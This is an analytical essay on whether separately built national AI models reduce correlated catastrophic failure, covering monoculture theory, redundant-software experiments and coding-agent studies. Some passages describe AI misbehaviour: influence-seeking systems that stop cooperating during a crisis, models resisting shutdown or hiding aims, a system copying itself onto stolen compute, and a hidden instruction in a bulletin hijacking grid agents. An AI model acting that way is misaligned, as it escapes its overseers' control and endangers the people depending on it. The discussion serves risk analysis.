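# Does a Diversity of National AI Models Protect Against Correlated Catastrophic Failure?

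## The claim that separate national models would not fail together

A national model, also called a sovereign model, is a language model that a government builds, adapts or sponsors so that the country controls it. Governments usually justify the expense by saying that the model will handle the national language well, keep sensitive data under the country's control, and be safe from shutdown by a foreign company or government. Another argument is that separate national models would limit the damage from accidents. If ministries, banks and power companies everywhere relied on the same few models, one defect could do damage everywhere at once. According to this argument, models that different countries make separately should have different defects, so the damage from any one defect should stay local.

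The claim draws on a comparison with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Computer security researchers have long used the same comparison. Monoculture here means that many users depend on the same system or on systems that share parts. Its danger is correlated failure, in which several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two models each get one question in ten wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one question in a hundred. If both are wrong on five in a hundred, their failures are correlated. Engineers call it common-mode failure when systems fail together because of one shared cause, such as the same faulty component inside each.

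### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that calculates how a text is likely to continue. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the training software takes passages from a very large corpus, much of it web pages, and has the model predict each successive word or word fragment. It then measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of predictions, the result is a base model, which has most of the vocabulary, facts and reasoning skill of the eventual product but only continues text.

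Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings by people or other models, and they use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. This stage strongly influences what the assistant refuses, how readily it agrees with the user and how it behaves when it can operate software on its own.

Few teams need to train a model from scratch. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A team can give such a model continued pre-training, which means training it further to predict new text, often in a national language. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another.

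The label "national model" covers very different things. One country's engineers may pre-train a model from scratch on a corpus they assembled, while another's download a foreign open-weight model, train it further on national newspapers and statutes, and post-train it to local norms. Both countries hold the parameters and can run their models on their own machines. Even engineers who start from scratch will probably use public web text, a published network design, and the same training software as everyone else. Their compute kernels (low-level routines for single operations such as matrix multiplication) and accelerators (chips specialised for AI) will usually be the common ones too. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI products in general as the output of supply chains of outsourced models, data and tools, and argues that these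 chains lack the redundancy needed to isolate a failure and correct it easily.

### Errors, vulnerabilities and dispositions

Models can resemble each other in their errors, in their vulnerabilities and in their dispositions, and each resemblance opens a different route to disaster.

In *AI in Government*, the pseudonymous blogger prue (2025) imagines an unintended error shared by several major governments' AI models during a diplomatic standoff. The governments use the models to interpret ambiguous signals. The models have similar architectures, and their developers fine-tuned them on overlapping sets of public diplomatic texts. All of them classify a series of minor military drills as preparation for war and recommend aggressive countermeasures. Officials who have grown used to sound advice do not question it, and each side's response confirms the other's fears. prue concedes that the scenario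 is "somewhat absurd and imperfect", but it illustrates two conditions a shared error needs to become a catastrophe. All the models must face the same event, and people must fail to check their answers.

Attack transfer occurs when an attack made against one model also works on another. Suppose that grid operators in a dozen countries let AI agents manage switching, and an attacker hides text in a widely used technical bulletin that causes an agent to disregard its instructions. If the text works on only one country's model, one grid goes down, but if it transfers, a dozen go down in the same hour and no neighbour has power to spare. The rarity of such inputs gives little protection, because the attacker chooses the input and the moment. prue also raises the possibility of an exploit in the firmware of the Nvidia chips on which most advanced AI runs, which would reach different models without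 any attack on the models themselves.

Dispositions are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways across many situations, for example to refuse, deceive or resist shutdown. *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), gives the best-known account of how bad dispositions might produce a joint disaster. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because doing so helps it gain influence, so training may not remove such systems. They then behave usefully for as long as this serves their interests. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems malfunction, others then face conditions their training did not prepare them for, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano calls such a joint breakdown a "correlated automation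 failure", and he expects the world eventually to reach a point where it could not recover from one. If the automated systems of several countries had this disposition, one crisis could lead them all to stop cooperating, even without any communication between them.

How similar two models are in one of these ways is weak evidence of how similar they are in the others. A French and a Korean model could make quite different mistakes on a test and still resist shutdown in the same circumstances. Two models could also share most of their mistakes, yet an attack that works on one could fail on the other.

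### Where the argument comes from

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave algorithmic monoculture its first formal treatment in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They define it as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They start from the comparison with crops, then show that monoculture can do harm even without a shock comparable to a pathogen.

In their model two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one firm after the other in random order. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement, which is independent of its rival's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the identical ranking. A firm that hires second, after a rival that used the same ranking, must take that ranking's second choice. With a judgement of its own it would often get a candidate whom an independent look had put first. The proof raises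 the algorithm's accuracy to the exact point where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own judgement. Write U(H) for what a firm can expect when it hires first by its own judgement, and U(AH) and U(HH) for what it can expect when it hires second by its own judgement, after a rival that used the algorithm or its own judgement respectively. At the point of indifference, the combined quality of the two hires is:

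- both firms use the algorithm: U(H) + U(AH)
- both firms use their own judgement: U(H) + U(HH)

A firm that uses human evaluators does better when its rival also uses them than when its rival uses the algorithm (U(HH) > U(AH)), because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. If the algorithm's accuracy rises slightly further, each firm does strictly better using it whatever its rival does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than they would have without it.

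How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to threaten overall welfare gravely, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. In any case, the theorem applies only to a limited extent to national models, because countries do not usually choose one after another from a common list. The national argument draws instead on the older worry about a sudden shock, which Kleinberg and Raghavan mention but do not model.

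Separate national models are also not the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), published a year later, extended the analysis from identical systems to similar ones. It proposed the component-sharing hypothesis that systems built from shared components, such as training data or a base model, will tend to fail the same people. Its measure divides the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance, which is the product of the systems' separate failure rates. A value of 1 means no more joint failure than chance would give, and higher values mean that the systems tend to fail the same people.

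The researchers used credit and census records to test the effect of shared training data. They trained models for different tasks either on the same records or on separate samples of the same population. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but sharing records generally produced more people whom every model failed. The results for shared base models were mixed. With photographs, models that started from random parameters failed the same people more often than models that started from a common base, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They suspect that the base model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the small photo collection. With text, adapting the base model while leaving 99.92% of its parameters unchanged produced about as much joint failure as adjusting all of them.

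*Picking on the Same Person* therefore only partly supports the hypothesis, although *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites it without that qualification. The experiments used small classifiers and base models far weaker than current ones. They still suggest that the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of shared failure, and that a national team's choice of adaptation method may matter as much as its choice of base model.

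The argument about dispositions is separate and comes from AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Since 2020, alignment researchers have debated whether AI takeoff, the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, will be homogeneous or heterogeneous. In a homogeneous takeoff, the deployed systems are similar, and either all of them are aligned or none are.

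Those who expect homogeneity argue mostly from cost. Training an advanced model costs far more than running copies of it, so most organisations will copy or license one. A state that distrusts foreign AI will train its own, but a failed training run is so expensive that the state will use a method that has already worked elsewhere. Developers will also use existing AI systems to help build new ones, which may pass on the existing systems' flaws. On this view, a national model would differ little from foreign ones. If these models were misaligned, there would be no aligned systems to counter them, and there might be no early warning, since systems with the same hidden aims could all wait for the same opportunity.

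Sceptics grant that algorithms will converge, but they expect developers to fine-tune on very different data for different tasks, and they think alignment depends heavily on that fine-tuning. The usual reply is that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only points it at a task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Another objection is that a latecomer might copy the methods that make models capable but do too little safety work, so that some systems would be aligned and others misaligned. The historical evidence is mixed. Rival air forces in the Second World War all flew similar metal monoplanes, which suggests that direct competitors converge, but the Manhattan Project developed two bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work. The main disagreement is over whether dispositions form mostly in the parts of training that developers share or in the parts that differ,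 which experiments can examine.

The argument that governments hear most often for having many models has little to do with accidents. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said in a 2024 interview that he saw concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). According to Maddyness, he said at the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026 that several governments had told him they wanted sovereignty in AI and that he believed they were right. He argues that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that they need many assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press" (quoted in Doug Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

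That argument is about opinion and culture, and newspapers can offer varied views even if they all use the same printing works. LeCun's own proposal is similar. He backs Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, describes as a shared open base model from which participants make "sovereign derivative models" that follow their own languages, values and rules. The assistants would give different advice about an election or a family quarrel, but a flaw in the shared base could still reach all of them.

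Nobody seems to have set out the accident argument for national models in full. The post by prue comes closest, though it is about what governments should buy. It recommends a portfolio of different models, with several consulted on critical decisions, and cites the US Defense Department's rule from the 1960s to the 1980s that at least two plants must be able to make each critical military chip. An earlier comment by Carl Shulman under Christiano's post touches on the argument. He imagines a world in which the United States and China have lost control of their AI systems, including robot armies, while Japan's assistants and robot army still obey people because Japan solved alignment before its own systems took over.

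### The argument in three premises

Put together from these sources, the case for national diversity as protection against catastrophe runs as follows:

1. Separate development pipelines produce different models.
2. Different models fail on different occasions.
3. Failing on different occasions makes a catastrophe less likely.

The argument needs all three, and the sections that follow test each of them.

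Whether separate pipelines produce different models depends on how much the pipelines share. Project Tapestry would give each participant control of its own model but, by design, share the most expensive part of the pipeline. A country that adapts a foreign open-weight model similarly controls its own version but builds on weights that others can also use.

Different models do not necessarily fail on different occasions. The assumption that they do seems almost true by definition, and developers routinely rely on it when they use one company's model to check another's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether variety in data, architecture and provider keeps models from making similar errors. They found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them with different architectures.

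Dung and Mai (2025) point out that defence in depth, which stacks several safety measures so that one holds when another breaks, works only to the extent that the measures fail independently. National models rarely back each other up in this way. France's model does not catch the mistakes of Korea's unless somebody arranges for it to do so. More models also mean more chances for at least one to fail, and if a single failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, it does not help that the models fail at different times. Having many AI systems in operation can also make the world hard for people to understand, as Christiano mentions in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*.

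## When fewer simultaneous failures lower the risk, and when they raise it

Separate national models are safer than one shared model only if failures at different times do less harm than simultaneous failures. Whether they do depends on how many models must fail to cause a catastrophe, and simple probability is enough to show how.

### Five models with the same failure rate

Suppose five countries each run their own model, and each model has a 0.10 probability of failing on any one occasion, such as a crisis that all five governments put to their models in the same week. The expected number of failures per occasion is the sum of the five probabilities, 0.5, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation changes only how the failures are grouped. The same average could come from one failure on every second occasion or five failures on every tenth.

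If failures are fully correlated, the five models fail together or not at all, as five copies of one model would. If failures are independent, the failure of one model gives no information about the others. In an intermediate case, there is a 0.05 probability that a defect in software shared by the models disables all five, and otherwise each model fails independently with probability q. For each model to keep its overall failure rate of 0.10, 0.05 + 0.95q must equal 0.10, so q is about 0.0526.

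| Chance that | Full correlation | Independence | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five fail | 10% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| at least three fail | 10% | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| at least one fails | 10% | 41% | 27.5% |

If the five fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1⁵ (0.001%), and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵ (about 41%). With the shared cause, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.0526)⁵ (about 27%).

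The shared cause accounts for only half of each model's failures, but for nearly all of the 5% chance that all five fail together. Adding more models with the same defect would leave that chance at 5%. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar lower limit for fleets of AI agents that all run on one underlying model. The expected loss in a fleet's worst cases stays above a certain level, however many agents it has. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem.

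The chance that at least one model fails, by contrast, keeps rising with the number of countries. With fifty independent models it would be 99.5%. If each model had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, at least one of fifty independent models would fail on 4.9% of occasions, compared with 0.1% for fifty copies of one model.

If five simultaneous failures do five times the damage of one, correlation has no effect on the average damage. Correlation raises the average when five simultaneous failures do much more than five times the damage of one, and lowers it when one failure already does nearly all the damage that five would.

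### Why separate teams fail on the same occasions

Engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants faced this problem long before governments funded language models. To guard against programming errors, some had several teams write the same program separately and ran the versions side by side. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this method achieves even if the teams have no influence on each other.

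Their key quantity is θ(x), the probability that a version fails on input x, where the version is a random draw from everything that the available programmers might write. It measures how difficult the input is. The rate at which two versions fail together follows in three steps:

1. Fix the input x. Teams that do not influence each other amount to independent draws, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
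2. Let x vary as it does in use. The failure rate of a single version, p, is the average of θ(x) over the inputs. The rate at which both versions fail is the average of θ(x)².
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The two versions therefore fail together with probability p² + Var(θ).

A variance cannot be negative, so joint failures are never rarer than p², and they equal p² only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent. Failures are correlated even among reliable versions, because difficulty still varies when all versions handle most inputs correctly and a few versions fail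 on a small share of inputs.

Correlated failures can greatly reduce the benefit of a second program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A single program fails on 0.58% of occasions. If failures were independent, both programs in a pair would fail together on about 0.003% of occasions, but they do so on 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other also fails is p + Var(θ)/p, where p is a program's average chance of failure and θ is its chance of failure on a given input. This is higher than p because the first failure is evidence that the input was difficult.

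If a French and a Korean team build models without sharing code, the two models are still samples from the range that current methods can produce. Both will probably do badly on an unprecedented event or an instruction with two plausible readings. Similarly, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) write in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that programmers who share a training background or reference materials tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

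National teams often share much more than a background. If two teams adapted the same open-weight model, one model's failure on an input x makes the other's failure on x more likely. The two models then fail together on x with probability greater than θ(x)², so p² + Var(θ) understates the risk of joint failure. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* generalises the result to redundant hardware, with the operating environment in place of the input.

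### What different methods can achieve

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) models two teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On input x, the two versions fail together with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB), where pA and pB are the average failure rates, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

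Engineers call it forced diversity when they deliberately use different methods or parts to make systems fail on different occasions. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common. Versions made by method A fail on 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, while versions made by method B fail on 2% of the first and 18% of the second. Each method has an average failure rate of 10%, so two versions would fail together 1% of the time if their failures were independent. Two versions made by method A fail together 1.64% of the time, while a version from each method fail together 0.36% of the time.

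Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, but they still make a more modest case for forced diversity. If the methods are equally reliable on average, two different difficulty functions give fewer joint failures than one shared function, even when the covariance is positive. If method B is much less reliable, this advantage can disappear. Even if most of its failures are on other inputs, its versions may fail so often on the inputs that are hard for method A that the mixed pair does worse than two versions by method A. A government that avoids the best-known training recipe just to be different runs this risk, and the formula can be used to calculate how large the difference in difficulty must be to offset a higher failure rate.

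### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Researchers who compare language models usually report the pairwise error correlation (ρ), which measures how strongly two models' errors go together, averaged over all pairs. For the shared-cause case above, ρ is 0.47. Any two of the five models fail together 5.26% of the time, 4.26 percentage points more often than if they failed independently. Dividing this excess by 0.1 × 0.9 gives ρ.

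In a second case, 19% of occasions are hard. On those occasions each model fails independently with probability 0.526, and on the rest no model fails. Each model still fails 10% of the time, any two still fail together 5.26% of the time, and ρ is still 0.47. But all five fail together on only 0.77% of occasions instead of 5.0%, while at least three fail on 10.4% instead of 5.1%. Var(θ) is also the same in both cases, so the formula for two versions gives the same result for each. The chance that all of n versions fail depends on the average of θ(x)ⁿ, which gives extra weight to inputs on which nearly all versions fail.

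*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that ρ cannot determine the all-wrong rate (β), the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A system that selects one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on at most 1 − β of questions. In a pool of 67 models, β was 5.2% on one set of mathematics problems, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted, though that figure rests on only 17 problems.

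In the case with hard occasions, a government that asks five models and follows the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, slightly more often than if it had asked a single model. Eckhardt and Lee explain that on an input that more than half of all possible versions get wrong, each pair of versions added to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. Forced diversity does not always help with majority voting either. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in constructed cases, three versions built by three equally reliable methods can do worse under a two-out-of-three vote than three versions built by one method.

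All these formulas average over inputs in ordinary use, so they do not cover an attacker who chooses the input. In the five-input example of Littlewood and colleagues, the hardest input makes 70% of possible programs fail but arises on only 0.45% of occasions. An attacker who could submit it at will would have a 49% chance of making both programs in a randomly made pair fail, compared with a 0.37% chance that both fail in ordinary use. Against an attacker, the average difficulty matters less than whether any single input makes most of the models fail.

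### Catastrophes that need many failures, and catastrophes that need one

Economists have terms for the difference between harm that requires every model to fail and harm that requires only one to fail. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed public goods whose total supply is not the sum of individual contributions. A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. A best-shot good is as large as the largest contribution, as when many people pursue one prize and any of them might secure it for everyone. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the terms to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with city defences. A single wall protects a city only as well as its lowest point, but with several walls, only the highest counts.

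If a catastrophe happens only when every model fails, protection against it is a best-shot good, because one working model is enough. In the five-model example, independent failures cut the risk of such a catastrophe from 10% to 0.001%. If any single model could cause the catastrophe, protection is a weakest-link good, and independent failures raise the risk from 10% to 41%.

A catastrophic loss of essential services mostly requires many simultaneous failures, since a country whose grid fails alone can import power. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about finance, where the rest of the system absorbs one institution's error, but a shared model turns the error into a shock for everybody. Christiano's correlated automation failure also requires many systems to stop cooperating during the same crisis. In Shulman's scenario, the important thing is that Japan keeps control of its AI, although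 this would help the rest of the world only if the systems still under control could stop the others. The harm that Bommasani and colleagues study follows the same pattern for an individual, who can go to another bank or employer unless every system rejects them.

Having more models can raise the risk of catastrophes that need only one model to fail. Someone looking for the missing step in making a pathogen can ask every model within reach, and one answer could lead to a pandemic even if the other models refuse. One failure is also enough when a system copies itself out of its developer's control and survives on hired or stolen computers, unless others can find and remove it. Fifty models need fifty sets of safeguards where a shared model would need one, and an attacker can choose the model with the weakest.

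The diplomatic scenario that prue describes falls between the two classes, because it requires both governments to misread the same drills. Suppose each government's model misreads such events 10% of the time. Both will be wrong together 10% of the time if their errors coincide, and 1% of the time if their errors are independent. But if either government would launch a first strike because of its own model's mistake, a single error is enough, and independent models raise the chance of one from 10% to 19%. Diversity can therefore lower or raise the risk of the same war, depending on how quickly governments act on a warning.

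So far each model's failure rate has been fixed, but it depends on how much care governments choose to take. Varian finds that in the weakest-link case reliability depends on the participant with the least to gain from care relative to its cost, since nobody gains by being more careful than the most careless. When costs differ, adding participants tends to bring in someone whose costs are higher, and reliability falls. In the best-shot case one participant does all the work and the others rely on it, so total effort is lower than is best for the group. Several governments might each build a national model and leave the expensive safety work to the others, in which case the models would be diverse but perhaps only one would be sound. Hirshleifer likewise found that voluntary contributions fall further short of the ideal for best-shot goods than for weakest-link goods.

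The weakest-link problem remains even when every agent has good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who want only the common good and who can each decide, on their own judgement, to launch an initiative that affects everyone. The initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because one agent who overestimates its value is enough to launch it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much. The standard examples in the EA Forum (2022) entry on the unilateralist's curse include leaking information about weapons technology and one nation's decision to alter the climate by geoengineering.

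National models that advise governments, or act for them, could reproduce the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five models each wrongly approve a harmful project 10% of the time, and that one approval is enough to start it. If their errors are independent, the project starts 41% of the time. If all five share the same errors, it starts 10% of the time. The usual remedies are to decide as a group, deliberate before acting or defer to the others' judgement, but each gives up some of the independence that national models would provide.

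*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and his co-authors, disputes that unilateral action is dangerous on balance. It points out that they concede the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. The objection has force for ordinary decisions, where a lone dissenter may save a group from a bad consensus. It is weaker for irreversible acts, because the harm from one engineered pandemic could outweigh the benefits of many good unilateral decisions.

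### Several small failures or one worldwide failure

A count of failures doesn't measure what happens afterwards. Someone who favours national diversity can accept the 41% and still argue that the world may be able to survive several smaller failures and learn from them, but perhaps not a single worldwide one.

In the five-model example, suppose the world can recover as long as at least three models still work, because countries with working models can help the others. Of the occasions on which anything fails, 98% leave at least three models working under independence, 81% with the shared cause, and none under full correlation. Over ten occasions, including any on which nothing fails, the chance of at least one unrecoverable failure is 8% under independence, 41% with the shared cause and 65% under full correlation. These figures assume that nobody learns from earlier failures. If each small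 failure leads the other countries to repair the same weakness, the risk under independence falls further. Under full correlation, such learning can't help because the first failure is already unrecoverable.

The reply holds only if the failures stay small. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if human review cannot intercept an irreversible action, neither detection nor later repair can substitute for preventing it. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model in advance. That advice suits harms that spread through a fleet and grow with its size. But if a single action by one model could be both irreversible and catastrophic, prevention has to work in every model, and more developers means more places where it can fail.

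Engineers also learn most from failures in systems similar to their own. If a defect in the Korean model comes from a training method that France also used, French engineers can look for it in their model and may know how to fix it. They would learn little about their own model from a Korean failure if the two were thoroughly different, so the diversity that makes failures less likely to coincide also makes each one less instructive. Small failures also provide no information about a hidden disposition that appears only in a general crisis. Separate training would help against such a disposition only if it left some of the models without it.

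## Evidence from software made by separate teams, coding agents and countries

In the late 1970s engineers began to test whether ordinary programs written by separate teams would fail on different occasions. In N-version programming, N teams write programs from the same specification, and a voting routine takes the majority output. With three versions, a mistake in only one of them does no harm.

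Two versions of a program are enough if the system can fall back on a safe state when they disagree. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. A government that consults several AI models could copy this arrangement only for decisions that have a similarly safe default. A diplomatic crisis may not have one, because doing nothing may be as dangerous as acting.

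### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper reports the best-known test of the method. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program.

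Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The students' universities did not explain the pattern, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. One Irvine version failed on all 323 inputs where a particular Virginia version failed, though by chance the two would probably have shared no failures.

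The main explanation is that some parts of the problem were harder than others for nearly everyone, which is the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts.

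Programs with different mistakes can also fail on the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced some joint failures to logical errors with nothing obvious in common, and concluded that certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes another mechanism, error masking. If an output is true whenever any one of several conditions is true, a wrongly calculated condition has no visible effect unless all the others are false. Inputs that make the others false therefore expose errors in every version at once. The launch program contains many such steps, so Bishop thinks it may be something of a worst case, and other kinds of programs may show less correlation.

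Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method, blamed the result on a casual programming process. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a later NASA experiment, with twenty versions from four universities and a stricter process, had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Bishop's review partly supports each side. Dependent failures also limited the reliability gain in the NASA experiment, but in a later flight-control experiment, where versions were tested far more before acceptance, three versions voting together were on average about thirteen times as reliable as one. Bishop concludes that diversity inspires most confidence when each version is already unlikely to contain a fault.

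Bishop also describes an experiment in which teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection system under good quality control. Every remaining fault came from omissions or ambiguities in their shared specification. Five of these faults appeared in only one version, and two appeared in two versions. The nearest equivalent for language models is an ambiguous instruction given to several national models in the same wording.

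A follow-up to that project measured how often pairs of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In the second group, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0, so the two faults could never cause a failure together. Littlewood and Miller thought such negative correlation was possible, and this result shows that it does occur, at least between single faults.

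Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions voting, which is about seventeen times lower. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the voting system would have failed at a rate of roughly 0.000001, so correlation made its failure rate about forty times higher.

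Even these measurements cover only failures frequent enough to count. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Similarly, no feasible number of trials would show that two national AI models fail independently on a catastrophic event that might happen once in decades.

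### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, or 69 attempts in all. The models came from four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor) and one Chinese company, Alibaba, whose Qwen family supplied four of the 23. Forty-eight versions passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

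| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions should fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three versions voting | about 40 | 131 |

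The agents' joint failures were 3.7 times the number expected by chance, compared with ten times for the students in 1986. The lower ratio does not show that the agents' versions were more independent, because one bad version accounts for most of the 115 expected coincidences. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so it should often fail alongside other versions by chance. Without it, the same formula gives about 31 expected coincidences, and the excess is larger than the students'.

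Nearly all the joint failures come from one geometry mistake, concentrated in two of the fifteen conditions. Both conditions require the program to determine whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through them. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is enormous, although a small circle would contain them all. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which some Gemini versions read an angle condition differently from the reference program. The circle mistake looks more like a plain geometry error, of the kind the students made.

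The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. In the 1986 study, no input caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail. A majority vote among three versions corrects a mistake only if at most one of them makes it. About 31% of the possible trios from the 48 versions contain at least two that share this fault, compared with a 37.5% chance that a single version picked at random has it, so voting gives little protection against it.

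Voting worked much better against the one very bad version than against the circle mistake. Single versions averaged 387 failures. The very bad version contributed 218 of these, and voting removed nearly all of them because the other versions rarely fail on the same inputs. The circle mistake contributed about 157, and trios still averaged 131 failures, almost all from this mistake. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, which is true for faults that only one version has. But the median version and the median trio both had no failures, so the fall in the average mostly reflects the removal of a single outlier.

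Changing the agent system did not reliably produce different failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs where versions from different agent systems each failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. OpenAI's Codex was the only system whose accepted versions never failed. These comparisons do not separate American from Chinese models, because Ron and colleagues break the results down by agent system and programming language, not by the developer's country, and one system ran both Qwen and Google's Gemma.

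The experiment was also limited to a single program and one attempt per configuration. The specification has been public for decades, so some models' training data may have included it or solutions to it. Ron and colleagues list shared training text and overlapping model lineages as possible reasons for the correlation.

### Which models fail together

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), compared pairs of models directly. It asked twelve models from American, Chinese and French developers to solve 224 programming contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions per problem in each of five programming languages with each of three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded the solutions that failed three basic tests, about 41% of the total, and examined whether the rest failed on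 the same inputs.

The researchers measured the benefit of voting by dividing the improvement it brought by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. This ratio was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five, but only 0.27 and 0.24 when one model wrote every version. Using different models clearly helped, but voting still brought less than half of the theoretical benefit, and adding versions did not recover the rest. Different programming languages helped a little and different prompts hardly at all. The chance that a solution passed every test rose only from 0.88 for one version to 0.91 for five.

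Correlation was stronger on difficult inputs. The researchers scored each pair of solutions by how many standard deviations its shared failures exceeded chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This weakens the case that diversity will help in unusual conditions. Part of the excess over chance comes from the method, which treats all tests within a category as equally hard.

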